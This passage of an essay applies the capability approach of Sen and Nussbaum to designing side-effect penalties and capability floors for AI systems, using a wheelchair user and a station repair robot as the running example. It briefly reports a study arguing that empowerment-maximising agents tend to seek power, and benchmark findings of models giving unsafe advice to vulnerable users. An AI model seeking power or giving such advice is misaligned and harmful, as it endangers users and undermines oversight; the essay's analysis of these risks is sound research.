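A *conversion factor* is a feature of a person or her surroundings that affects how well she can turn a resource into a capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* divides these factors into personal, sociopolitical and environmental. Personal factors include health, strength and skills. The same food can nourish two people differently, and books are of little use to someone who cannot read. Sociopolitical factors include laws, customs and the power that other people hold over the person. A woman may own a car that her family will not let her drive. Environmental factors include distance, terrain, climate and the presence of roads.

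The wheelchair user has trouble with the buses because of the combination of her body and the steps. A ramp would solve the problem as well as stronger legs would. For the same reason, Pogge could describe a silent traffic signal as a fault in the street.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, change Sen's formula to show the different factors. In slightly altered notation,

b = f(x; s, k)

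where s describes the society a person lives in and k describes the person. They count as an "interaction" anything another person or an AI system does that changes the goods she can get, her own characteristics, or the conditions of her society. This is a good checklist for side effects. A robot can leave all her goods alone and still injure her, or resurface a platform so that it no longer lies level with the train, and a resource penalty would register neither.

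In *Ranking opportunity sets in the space of functionings* (Farina, Peluso and Savaglio, 2003), people with equal incomes differ by type in how much of each functioning they get from one unit of a good. Being worse at converting a good into functionings has the same effect as paying a higher price for it. Suppose the wheelchair user has £40 a week for travel. The train costs £2 a trip and an accessible taxi £10, so closing the station cuts her from 20 trips a week to 4. Her neighbour switches to a £2 bus and loses no trips. She would need an extra £160 a week to make 20 trips again, and if no taxi in the town takes wheelchairs, no amount of money would restore them.

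The same reasoning applies to poverty, which Sen, as Schokkaert reports, thinks can be both absolute and relative. People in every society need to be able to appear in public without shame, but the clothes they need for this differ greatly between societies. Someone can therefore own more than most people elsewhere and still lack a basic capability.

### Why "reason to value"?

Foster reports that Sen defines capabilities as the real freedoms people have to achieve the beings and doings they "value and have reason to value". The condition that people value them excludes trivial options, such as being allowed to hop home when you can walk.

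Sen did not think a person's present attitudes settle how well off she is. He objected to measuring well-being by happiness or satisfied desires for two reasons. First, an ill and hungry person may be fairly content because she has learned to expect little, so measuring her contentment misses her physical condition. Second, valuing a life takes reflection, which being happy or wanting something need not involve. Sen thought happiness could still count as one functioning among others. He also rejected inferring well-being from people's choices, since they often choose for reasons other than their own good.

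London and Heidari make the same distinction with two functions: v measures how well a way of living fits a person's considered goals, and u represents any other preference she might act on. It doesn't matter which one she follows when choosing between two pencils, but when the choice is momentous and u departs from v, London and Heidari call it a breakdown in her agency.

Sen's phrase leaves open who decides what a person has reason to value. Sen wants public discussion to decide this, while Nussbaum has proposed a list. Still, the robot needs much less information to judge what she has reason to value than to learn her preferences. It can assume with confidence that she has reason to value being able to get about, whether or not she plans to go anywhere this week.

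### Leaving some lives unranked

Sen allows the valuation of functionings to be a partial ordering. One way to get such an ordering is to rank one life above another only when it scores higher under every reasonable set of weights. In the earlier example, Ann gives two goods equal weight, and Ben gives the second three times the weight of the first. If the numbers now stand for two functionings, such as mobility and health, Ann and Ben both put (3, 3) above (2, 2), so the ordering does too. They disagree about (4, 1) and (2, 2), so the ordering leaves that pair unranked.

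This breaks the circle of comparisons that made a single index impossible, because two of the four comparisons depended on one person's weights and are reversed under the other's. However, the ordering also fails to rank two of Ann's situations that she could easily rank herself.

Partial rankings have fewer gaps as people agree on more about the weights. If everyone accepts that a unit of health is worth at most one and a half units of mobility, (4, 1) ranks above (2, 2), because it wins by 5.5 to 5 even at the weight least favourable to it. Partial rankings therefore solve only part of the index problem. They can settle many comparisons before anyone has fixed the weights, but not those that depend on the remaining disagreement.

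Sen thinks the ranking should stay incomplete, because a complete one would hide a real disagreement. London and Heidari add that putting every part of a life on one scale implies that a person could always make up for losing one part with enough of another, which many followers of Kant deny. Their v therefore gives a list of scores, one for each of the person's goals. A life is *maximal* if no other life within her reach scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. She may have many maximal lives, and the model gives no way to choose between them.

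Farina and colleagues give a complete ranking of capability sets. They suppose that a social observer sets a target level for each functioning, such as an average or a poverty line, and they rank the sets by how close each comes to these targets. They leave open what would justify using the same targets for everyone. The distances also depend on the units in which we measure health and education.

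Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, gets a number by a different route. He treats a capability as a function that takes the world from one state to another, and lets a person combine capabilities in sequence. The value of her capabilities C is the value of the best state she can bring about with them. If the city adds a bus line b, her gain is

G = V(C with b) − V(C)

In his example, Aditi lives too far from an ice cream shop to walk there. A bus line helps her because she can walk to the stop and ride. It doesn't help someone with a car. A designer could reverse the subtraction to penalize removing something.

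Combining capabilities reveals losses that a list of resources would understate. If the wheelchair user needs a lift to reach the platform, breaking the lift harms her as much as closing the station would. But V is again indirect utility, which values a set of options only by the best one in it. Sen considered this method, which he called "elementary evaluation", in 1985 and saw that it leaves out the value of freedom itself.

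Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, think that people who search for such a number misread Sen. They argue that a theory that merely substitutes capability for utility keeps the formal structure of the welfare economics it was meant to replace.

### Can anyone observe a capability set?

We can see what people achieve, but not what else they could have achieved. A robot that spends a year watching the wheelchair user and a neighbour who likes trains will see both always take the train. If it learns tastes from behaviour, it will conclude that both prefer the train and predict that both will make do with a bus if the station closes.

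Researchers can ask people instead. Many household surveys already include questions about what people are able to do, what they have access to and what stops them. Schokkaert reports that Anand and colleagues built a questionnaire with more than 60 indicators of capability, which has been used in two national surveys, in the UK and Argentina. Schokkaert concedes that listing all of a person's options directly is probably not feasible.

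Another reply is to record functionings more fully, so that fasting and starving count as different. Schokkaert finds this more promising for empirical work than evaluating whole sets, though researchers then have to understand how each person came to choose. Physical obstacles are simpler to handle, because the robot can measure the step even though it can't observe the wheelchair user's capability set.

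Capability sets also depend on what other people do. Suppose the train has one wheelchair space and two residents need it on the same morning. Either could take the space, so each seems to have the capability, but they can't both take it. The economist Kaushik Basu raised this problem in his review of Sen's 1985 book. It is not clear how to define one person's capability set when the outcome depends on everybody's choices.

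Relying on survey answers brings back the problem of adaptation. A person who has learned to expect little may report few obstacles because she no longer tries to do the things they would prevent. The question "Could you see a doctor this week?" is less prone to this problem than "Are you satisfied with your health?", and an interviewer can check the first answer against the distance to the clinic.

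Not every surprising answer is a result of adaptation, though. When the researcher David Clark interviewed poor South Africans about what makes a good life, many said Coca-Cola was an important part of it. It has little nutritional value, but they associated it with relaxing and social life, which an outside expert with a list of nutritional needs would have missed.

### Does weak resolve make a person less free?

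The philosopher Nicolas Côté asked whether a measure of freedom should count obstacles inside a person. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on his article, describes his main example, in which Willy and Regina have the same four options every evening for a week: job applications, logic problems, essays, or drinks with friends. Both would love to go out, but both have resolved to work. Regina reliably keeps her resolutions, while Willy almost never does. Côté judges that Willy is less free, even though their opportunity sets are identical.

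He lets an option belong to a set by degrees. Each option gets a number from 0 to 1, the chance that the person would succeed in choosing it if she intended to, and the size of the set is the sum of these numbers. If Regina scores 1 on all four options, her total is 4. If Willy scores 1 on drinking and 0.2 on each of the three kinds of work, his total is 1.6. On this measure, someone with a single fully accessible option is freer than someone with three options at 0.3 each.

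The commentary argues that the idea matters more for social obstacles than for weak will, since it lets a measure of freedom reflect unequal resources. It also suits the town's unreliable transport. Keep the assumption that each line breaks down independently on one day in ten, and apply Côté's number to getting to work:

| Resident | All four lines | A: three buses | B: red bus and train | Loss from closing the station | Loss from blocking two buses |
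|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can use any vehicle | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 |
| Needs step-free access | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Spare buses now have a small value, which they lacked when a capability counted only as present or absent. The robot should keep the station open if the chance that the resident needs step-free access is above about 1%.

Sen seems to agree with Côté about inner obstacles. He proposed looking at a person's "actual ability to achieve", and Schokkaert takes this to mean that the measure should include limits on people's capacity to make decisions, such as those caused by their social background. The opposite view holds people responsible for what they do with their opportunities. That can be harsh because people sometimes choose very badly, and it is unclear how long they should be held responsible for mistakes they made at twenty.

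Counting weak resolve creates a problem for a side-effect penalty. If a robot locks the pub and Willy, with nothing to tempt him, then works whenever he intends to, his total rises from 1.6 to 3. A penalty based on the total would therefore let the robot lock up anything it thought bad for him. Penalizing each lost option separately, without credit for gains, avoids this.

The other result is harder to avoid. The penalty is 0.2 for destroying Willy's essays and 1 for destroying Regina's, so the robot has less reason to be careful with his. It also has less reason to protect any option that poverty or poor health already makes hard for someone to reach. A designer could base the penalty on an option's full value when the robot destroys it, and use Côté's number only when the robot itself makes an option harder to reach.

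### Benefit and assistance from AI systems

London and Heidari use Sen's framework to define when an AI system really helps someone. They criticise an earlier model in which a robot assists a human if the two pursue a goal the human has set. Under that model, help counts as assistance even if the goal is trivial or the means are unethical. They argue that an assistive system has to enable projects that contribute to the person's real freedom or well-being.

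They require a permissible interaction to leave her at least one way of living that meets a basic minimum in every important respect, and to respect the life plans she has on reflection. When AI systems depart from the ideal, the results include unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. Closing the station violates the first condition if it leaves the wheelchair user with no way to get about, but it may still meet that condition for her neighbour, who can take a bus.

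The first condition is either met or not, so it could be used to forbid a repair but not to calculate a penalty. London and Heidari say they mean the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and developers, and do not currently intend anyone to turn it into code and automate compliance. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) has a similar aim for policymakers, who would use its framework to consider what an AI system enables people to do as well as its risks.

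### What people leave unsaid

A system meant to protect people's capabilities has to know their conversion factors, which people seldom mention. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer such constraints and give advice that works within them. It has 400 short messages from invented people asking for help, each based on a situation documented in a United Nations or human rights report. The messages never state the constraint. In one, a girl in Afghanistan, where the authorities bar girls over twelve from secondary school, watches her twin brother leave for class each morning.

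The researchers wrote the messages by hand, because models named the constraint outright, hid it too well or wrote like outside observers. They then showed 57 people from 37 countries messages set in their own regions and asked them to guess who was writing. The readers recognised the situation in 189 of the 200 messages checked. Social factors such as law and custom account for 341 of the 400 scenarios, environmental factors for 45 and personal ones for only 12, so the benchmark offers little evidence about cases like the wheelchair user's.

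Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The scores covered whether the reply showed an understanding of the situation, whether the person could act on the advice, whether the tone was right and how safe the advice was to follow. The table shows six of the fifteen models.

| Model | Understanding | Feasible advice | Tone | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.08 |
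| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.09 | 3.60 | 4.07 | 2.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.07 | 3.02 | 3.83 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.87 | 2.92 | 3.87 | 2.95 |
| LFM2-24B | 2.11 | 1.51 | 2.25 | 1.91 |

All fifteen models scored higher on understanding than on feasible advice, by 24% on average. However, the two scales measure different things, so a 4 on one need not equal a 4 on the other. Comparing models within each scale is more convincing. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash understood the situations about equally well, but the newer model's advice scored more than half a point higher. So giving usable advice takes more than recognising the constraint.

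No model averaged above 3.08 for safety. Claude Opus 4.8 gave much more feasible but slightly less safe advice than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the errors Iranmanesh and colleagues describe involve advice that depends on working institutions. When a woman was under pressure to marry her rapist, models told her to call the local police. Models also advised a child in debt bondage at a brick kiln to talk openly with his father and practise mindfulness. The strongest models also sounded the most caring, which could make unsafe advice more persuasive.

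The scores depend mainly on a single automated judge, which was also one of the models under test. Its judgments agreed well with those of annotators from the regions on a sample, and a second judge from another company gave similar scores on a subset. All the messages are in English, and local readers have checked only half of them.

The benchmark tests advice rather than actions, but a repair robot could make the same mistake. It might infer from the ramp at the resident's front door that she uses a wheelchair, and still report that closing the station leaves her three good ways to get to work.

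## Should some capabilities be protected by a floor instead of being traded off?

Suppose the robot knows that the resident can board the train but none of the buses. So far the two repairs have cost the same, so even a tiny penalty on her loss was enough to keep the station open. If closing the station is cheaper, the robot weighs the saving against her ability to get about, and closes the station if the saving is large enough. A *floor* prevents this by setting a minimum level of a capability that nobody may trade against gains elsewhere. Nussbaum has built a theory of justice on floors of this kind.

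### Ten capabilities, each with a threshold

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) starts from human dignity, arguing that some living conditions allow a life worthy of it and others don't. She identifies ten freedoms whose removal makes a life unworthy of human dignity. The last column of the table gives a side effect that could threaten each one (these examples are not hers).

| Central capability | What a person should be able to do | A side effect that threatens it |
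|---|---|---|
| Life | Live a life of normal length | Disabling a smoke alarm |
| Bodily health | Have good health, food and shelter | Cutting off the heating in winter |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, make reproductive choices | Closing the only step-free station |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Learn, think and create, with free expression and worship | Deleting a school's teaching materials |
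| Emotions | Love, grieve and be angry without crippling fear | Recording conversations at home |
| Practical reason | Form an idea of a good life and plan her own | Making her decisions without telling her |
| Affiliation | Live with others and have their respect as an equal | Closing the only meeting hall |
| Other species | Live in relation to animals, plants and nature | Felling the town's wood |
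| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation | Paving over a playground |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, hold property and seek work on equal terms | Blocking the road to a polling station |

Nussbaum presents her list as a proposal and expects challenges to particular items. She would begin a defense of including play by pointing to the many women who do a full day's paid work and then all the housework and childcare. She argues that time to play is both part of a worthwhile life and a means to one.

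In Nussbaum's theory, a just society has to bring every citizen above an ample threshold on all ten central capabilities. Neither money nor plenty of one capability can make up for a shortfall in another. A government that violates someone's religious freedom has wronged that person even if they are comfortable, well fed and secure in every other way. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) contrasts this with putting a price on freedoms. Some motorcyclists might pay a lot for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Nussbaum holds that justice entitles people to vote but not to ride without a helmet. In this example, a designer who based the weights in a side-effect penalty on what people would pay would protect helmetless riding more than voting.

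Society owes people capabilities rather than functionings, so it must make sure that they can vote but need not make them do so. The Amish, for example, think it wrong to take part in political life, but can still support other citizens' right to do so. Nussbaum makes an exception for children, whom the state may require to go to school, and another for respectful treatment, because a government should not offer people the option of being humiliated, even if they could avoid it for a penny. A floor on functionings would give the robot a reason to push the resident into going to work, while a floor on capabilities would only require it to leave the resident able to go.

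### Sen's case against a fixed list

Sen has never given such a list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he argues that people assess capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or judging respect for human rights, and have to select and weigh the relevant ones through public discussion each time. He adds that a "fixed and final" list for every purpose would ignore progress in understanding.

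Nussbaum replies that without a list, we can't judge whether a society is just. Freedoms conflict, as when businesses' freedom to pollute limits everyone else's freedom to enjoy clean air. Some are trivial, like being able to whistle "Yankee Doodle" while standing on one's head, and others are bad. She reports that Sen told her in a public discussion in 2001 that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. She finds this unconvincing because some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust in themselves.

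Measures that count options have a serious problem, because they can penalize helpful actions. If a robot mends the lock on a front door, would-be burglars lose the option of getting in that way, and a penalty on lost options would count this as damage. A list of protected capabilities would not include the option to burgle a house.

Nussbaum's and Sen's positions are closer than they look. Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision and keeps the items general so that each nation can specify them differently. She thinks, for instance, that a free speech right that suits Germany might be too restrictive for the United States. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, argues that the capability approach in general serves too many purposes to have one list, but that each particular theory or application needs its own selection. She reads Sen as opposing a single list for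 everything and favouring procedures for deciding which capabilities matter in each case.

Robeyns had already proposed such a procedure in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality* (2003), with five criteria meant to reduce bias in selecting capabilities. She used it to draw up a list for studying gender inequality in Western societies, and found women worse off than men on some dimensions and better off on a few.

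Choosing the list by public deliberation is not neutral either. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, points out that Sen treats public deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about it. *Making Capability Lists* compares Sen's position with Nussbaum's and sides with her view that philosophical theory should establish the list.

Even Sen's view allows a list of capabilities for a particular application such as a side-effect rule. Who should write that list is still disputed.

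### A floor as a rule for the robot

Let cₖ(a) be how much of capability k a person has after the robot takes action a, and let τₖ be the threshold for that capability. A floor then gives the rule

choose the action a with the highest r(a), among those with cₖ(a) ≥ τₖ for every protected capability k

The condition has to hold for each affected person separately, because Nussbaum's thresholds belong to individuals and not to groups. A weighted penalty instead gives

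choose the action a with the highest r(a) − the sum over k of wₖ · max(cₖ(baseline) − cₖ(a), 0)

As before, we measure the wheelchair user's mobility by her chance of being able to get to work on a given day. It is 0.9 while the station is open and 0 once it closes. We set the floor at 0.8 and measure the robot's reward in thousands of pounds saved. If mobility has a weight of 50, closing the station incurs a penalty of 0.9 × 50 = 45, so a saving of more than £45,000 outweighs it. With a weight of 500, the saving has to exceed £450,000.

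| Saving from closing the station | Penalty with weight 50 | Penalty with weight 500 | Floor at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | Stays open | Stays open | Stays open |
| £100,000 | Closes | Stays open | Stays open |
| £1 million | Closes | Closes | Stays open |

Whatever finite weight the designer chooses, some saving is large enough to outbid it. No saving can outbid the floor.

If no repair in a real town could save more than £2 million, a weight of 2,300 would always keep the station open. But that weight would also apply to small losses. A timetable change that lowered the resident's chance from 0.90 to 0.89 would incur a penalty equal to £23,000, so the robot would refuse many useful jobs to avoid losses she would hardly notice. The designer could penalise only the shortfall below 0.8, but then lowering her chance to 0.79 would also incur a penalty of just £23,000, which an ordinary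 saving could outweigh. A floor at 0.8 can ignore small losses well above that level and still forbid every loss that takes her below it.

The floor rules out trading one capability for another, but it still lets the robot provide the same capability by different means. If the robot can arrange accessible taxis that get the resident to work on at least 80% of days, it may close the station. With a weight of 50 instead of a floor, a robot that closes the station will pay for taxis only if they cost less than £45,000, and otherwise it will accept the penalty. With a floor, it must either provide the taxis at whatever cost or leave the station open.

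### Security and losses that spread

A floor on the chance of getting to work has to apply over some period. If the robot checks the chance against the floor every morning, it can never close the station, even for a day of repairs. If it checks the average over a year, it can close the station for up to 40 days, because 0.9 × 325/365 is just above 0.8. But the resident may lose her job long before it reopens.

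The political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue in *Disadvantage* (2007), and again in their reply to Nussbaum, *On Fertile Functionings* (2013), that people need to be able to sustain a functioning over time and to be free from the worry of losing it. They call a disadvantage *corrosive* if it is likely to cause disadvantages in other parts of life, as homelessness or drug addiction does. A *fertile functioning* is likely to improve other parts of life, and they suggest having a supportive network of friends as one example. They want public policy to give priority to preventing corrosive disadvantages and building fertile functionings.

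Nussbaum adopts these ideas, though she complains that Wolff and de-Shalit are unclear about whether the functioning or the capability has the good effects. She illustrates security with Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. A loan from her brothers gave her work and better health, but they could call it in or turn her out of the house at any time. A loan from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, gave her the same capabilities on terms she could rely on.

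A floor for the robot therefore needs a limit on how long any single interruption may last as well as a yearly average. That limit should be strictest where one loss causes others, so the designer has to work out how soon a missed journey leads to a lost job and then unpaid rent. Security also matters when the robot holds the only key to the station. The resident could get to work every day and still be as dependent on the robot as Vasanti was on her brothers. Reassuring her would not make her secure, since Nussbaum treats security as an objective matter and says a government doesn't provide it by bewitching people into feeling secure.

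### When every action breaks a floor

Suppose a water main under the station is about to fail. Repairing it would close the station for months and put the wheelchair user below the floor for mobility. Leaving it would cut off the water to a block of flats and put the tenants below the floor for health. Every action, including doing nothing, puts somebody below a floor, so the rule permits none of them, whereas a weighted penalty would always produce an answer.

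Nussbaum calls such choices tragic because every option wrongs someone. But she argues that this doesn't make the options impossible to rank. In Aeschylus's play *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles does a horrible wrong by choosing to kill his brother, but letting the city be destroyed would clearly be worse. She criticises Sen for treating tragic choices as cases in which no ranking is possible.

So the robot needs a further rule for these cases, such as minimising the weighted shortfalls below the floors. This brings back the index problem, but only where floors conflict. The robot should also report the conflict to people who can create new options. Poor parents in India often felt they had to keep their children out of school because the family needed the children's wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and, according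 to Nussbaum, the programme has almost eliminated illiteracy there. A robot that only minimised a penalty would have compared the loss of wages with the loss of schooling and chosen the smaller, without reporting that the families needed a better option.

### People already below the line

If the station lift has been broken for a year, the wheelchair user's mobility is 0 whatever the robot does. A strict floor would then forbid every action, including mending a street lamp. The designer can avoid this by comparing with the baseline:

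cₖ(a) ≥ the smaller of τₖ and cₖ(baseline)

The robot may not push anyone from above the line to below it, or push anyone already below it further down. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot done nothing, doing nothing always satisfies this condition, so the robot always has a permitted action.

The drawback is that the system may do nothing even when the result is terrible. In the water main case, the robot would have to let the pipe burst, because the baseline includes the tenants' loss but not the resident's. A driverless car would be allowed to let itself crash. I think the designer should use the softer condition for bystanders and the strict one for people the system is responsible for keeping safe, such as the car's passengers.

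Even so, the softer condition gives the robot no reason to repair the lift. Nussbaum would object, because she holds that securing a capability takes material and institutional support as well as non-interference. A designer can add a reward for raising people who are below the floor, but most of the duty to provide that support falls on the town.

### Losses above the line

A neighbour who can climb steps has a much higher than 0.8 chance of getting to work after either repair, so the floor doesn't help the robot choose. In the town with forty bus lines, the robot could block thirty-nine of them to save a pound, and each bus rider would still have a 0.9 chance.

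Nussbaum accepts this limit. Her theory specifies a minimum and leaves open how a society should treat inequalities above it. The robot still has to choose among the actions that keep everyone above the floors, and it can take the one with the highest reward minus penalty. The designer can then set moderate penalty weights, because the floors already protect the vital capabilities.

For some capabilities, such as political rights, the floor is whatever other citizens have. Nussbaum argues that giving women half as many votes as men would insult them even if everyone had several votes. Housing may be different, since decent and ample housing could be enough for dignity even if some people had more.

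The rule also doesn't cover how the robot treats people while keeping them above the floor. Sen argues in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that the capability framework can't adequately analyse rights to fair processes. Two robots might leave the resident equally mobile even if one listened to her objections and the other ignored them. A designer who thinks she has a right to be heard has to add that right as a separate rule.

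### Estimates near the line

Suppose the robot estimates that a plan would leave the resident with a 0.82 chance of getting to work, and that its estimates have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.04. There is then about a 31% chance that the true figure is below the floor of 0.8. The simplest remedy is a safety margin. If the robot requires an estimate of at least 0.88, the chance of a breach falls to about 2% or less. The robot will then turn down some acceptable plans, but better measurement can shrink the margin. The robot's estimates of these chances, like its estimates of people's tastes, should rest on evidence it can't influence.

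Uncertainty about who a resident is causes a worse problem than uncertainty about how reliable a taxi is. Suppose a given resident has a 1% chance of using a wheelchair. If the station closes, her chance of getting to work, averaged over both possibilities, is 0.989, so a floor on the average would allow the closure. The robot should instead limit the chance of pushing anyone below the floor. If 500 residents each have an independent 1% chance of needing step-free access, closing the station has a more than 99% chance of putting at least one of them below it.

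The designer can't set the permitted chance at zero, because almost any action carries some tiny risk. A nonzero chance still doesn't let the robot trade the floor for reward, because the permitted chance stays the same however large the reward is.

Overman and Bayati's method also fixes a limit in advance. It adjusts the strength of a penalty until the rate of bad outcomes settles at or below a target. But the target applies to the overall rate, so the method could meet it while always failing the same person.

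### Thresholds that differ between countries

Nussbaum leaves the exact thresholds to each nation, within limits. She wants them to be demanding but achievable, because no nation could meet a very high threshold, and a very low one would fall short of what dignity requires. She leaves open whether rich and poor countries should have the same thresholds. Different thresholds seem disrespectful to people who happen to be born in a poor country, while identical ones might require transfers from rich countries and override nations' right to decide for themselves.

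A company that sells the same system in many countries could use each country's thresholds, but some governments set them far too low. A robot following local law in Afghanistan could help keep girls over twelve out of school. Nussbaum separates justifying a list of capabilities from enforcing it, and thinks that outsiders may recommend the list to every nation but may impose sanctions only in grave cases. The company's position is easier because it only has to limit its own product. It can set a common minimum that local thresholds may raise but never lower. It would then be refusing to push anyone below the minimum, but not forcing the government to do anything.

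### What recent AI work specifies

Recent work has used capabilities and human rights to evaluate AI systems and guide policy. Iranmanesh and colleagues note that written principles, often grounded in human rights, increasingly shape language models through training methods such as Constitutional AI. Their benchmark, which tests whether people can act on a model's advice, sets no pass mark, but its results show how a floor would change a choice between models.

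The evaluation combines most of its scores into a weighted total and reports two kinds of harm separately. Physical harm covers injury, arrest and death, and social harm covers punishment by the user's family, employer or community. GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest total, 4.39 out of 5, but scores only 2.68 on social harm, where 5 is the safest. If a buyer required an average of at least 3 on each kind of harm, only Kimi K2.6 would qualify out of the fifteen models. It ranks fifth on the total with 3.60, and its harm scores are 3.05 and 3.07, so a small error by the automated judge could disqualify it. A model that averages 3 could also still have given many people dangerous advice.

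Fourie's framework for policymakers sets out a process instead of thresholds. Participants agree on rules and procedures in a coordinative space and argue about what an AI system means for society in a communicative space. In a decision space, someone decides and answers for the decision. Fourie also describes the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into four classes of risk and bans the highest, unacceptable risk. The ban resembles a floor because no benefit can justify an exemption. But it applies to kinds of AI system, so a permitted system could still leave a particular person unable to get to work.

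### Who may write the list?

Nussbaum and Sen disagree about whether a philosopher or the public should choose the protected capabilities. Nussbaum would judge a proposed item by the quality of the argument for it, not by how many people support it, because unjust conditions can distort what people want. Sen would leave the choice to the people the policy affects. In practice the robot's manufacturer may make the choice, which neither of them defends.

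Instead of writing its own list, a manufacturer can start from one that is already publicly recognized. Robeyns reports that some researchers recommend the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for selecting capabilities in policy work. The manufacturer could apply it using Nussbaum's view that people have a right, in the relevant sense, only when they are able to exercise it. The floor for free movement would then concern whether the resident can get around, rather than whether the law lets her.

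An elected body such as the town council could then set the thresholds. It would have to decide how many days without a train are too many, and it could ask the wheelchair user. The council might still set the limit badly, and a majority who can climb steps has little reason to make it strict. That is a good reason to accept Nussbaum's view that the core of the list should not depend on a local vote, and to give residents a court or an ombudsman to appeal to when the council gets a threshold wrong.

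## What happens when an AI system is told to maximise human freedom?

Floors and side-effect penalties discourage a robot from taking things away from the resident, but they give it no reason to mend the station lift that broke a year ago. Some AI researchers have proposed making people's freedom the system's goal instead. The robot would then look for ways to widen what the resident can do, even though it still doesn't know what she wants.

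### Empowerment

The best-known measure for this purpose is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005. It treats the world like a telephone line. A person's actions go in at one end and later states of the world come out at the other, and her empowerment is the most information the line can carry:

E(s) = max over p(a) of MI(a; s′)

In this formula, a is a sequence of actions starting from state s, s′ is the resulting state, and p(a) gives the probability of choosing each sequence. MI is mutual information, the amount by which seeing s′ reduces an observer's uncertainty about a. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent whose actions do nothing has zero bits, and one with perfect control over N distinguishable states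 has log₂ N.

Suppose a drinks machine has two buttons, for tea and coffee. If both buttons produce tea, the customer has 0 bits. If each reliably produces its own drink, she has 1 bit. If the machine serves the wrong drink one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits.

The random choosing is only a way of testing the line. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, explains that the measure concerns how an agent could affect the world, and that the agent need not actually choose at random. A resident who takes the red bus every day still has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment with set A (the three buses) and 1 bit with set B (the red bus and the train). When every outcome is certain, empowerment therefore ranks sets exactly as counting does.

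The result also depends on whose empowerment the system maximises. Researchers first used the measure to make artificial agents explore, by rewarding them for their own control. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue on theoretical grounds that such an agent will tend to seek power even when power brings no extra reward. If two regions give the same reward, the agent prefers the one where it can take more actions and so has more control. The proposals below reward the system for a person's control instead.

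### An assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants. These often suggest a large block of code with one wrong assumption in it, which the programmer then has to find and fix. An assistant could ask her what she wants, but that interrupts her.

Exact empowerment is too hard to compute for text, so Ellis and colleagues used predictability as a substitute. When a programmer writes boilerplate, her typing is easy to predict and carries little information about how the program will turn out. The assistant should write that part and stop where her real choices begin. The researchers cut each human-written program at a random point and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose probability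 stayed above a threshold.

In a study of eighteen people, 78% preferred the assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test, a language model played the programmer on hard coding problems. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with assistants trained this way than with assistants given ordinary training on human-written code.

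This is good evidence that an assistant should stop at decision points, though the user study was small. It is weaker evidence for maximising empowerment in general, because the assistant learned to copy predictable stretches of human text and could not rearrange the programmer's surroundings to raise her score.

### Seven useless switches

An assistant with that ability could do badly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person might have any of four goals. A robot can switch on the controls that let her reach them or a board of seven switches that affect nothing she could want, but not both.

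The board gives her eight choices at each of three steps, because she can flip one of its seven switches or none. That makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The useful controls allow only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, because she can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore gives her the board, and she reaches none of the four goals. Adding more switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large.

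Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether controls do what people expect. If somebody swaps the wires behind a lift's two buttons, the buttons still lead to two different floors, so the passenger's empowerment is unchanged, but she arrives at the wrong floor every time until she discovers the swap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a similar result for *goal revelation*, which measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. In their example, goal revelation is 0.9 bits both for a working interface that delivers the intended outcome 90% of the time and for a scrambled one that never does.

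A guarantee does hold in the other direction. If a person can reliably attain each of her possible goals, and no outcome satisfies two of them at once, then goal revelation and empowerment must both be high. A designer who wants people to attain their goals should therefore measure attainment directly.

In 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state 57.8% of the time. Goal revelation and a score based on attainment agreed 41.8% of the time. Random picks would agree only 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. But these environments contained no useless switches or scrambled controls, which would reduce agreement.

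### The human power metric

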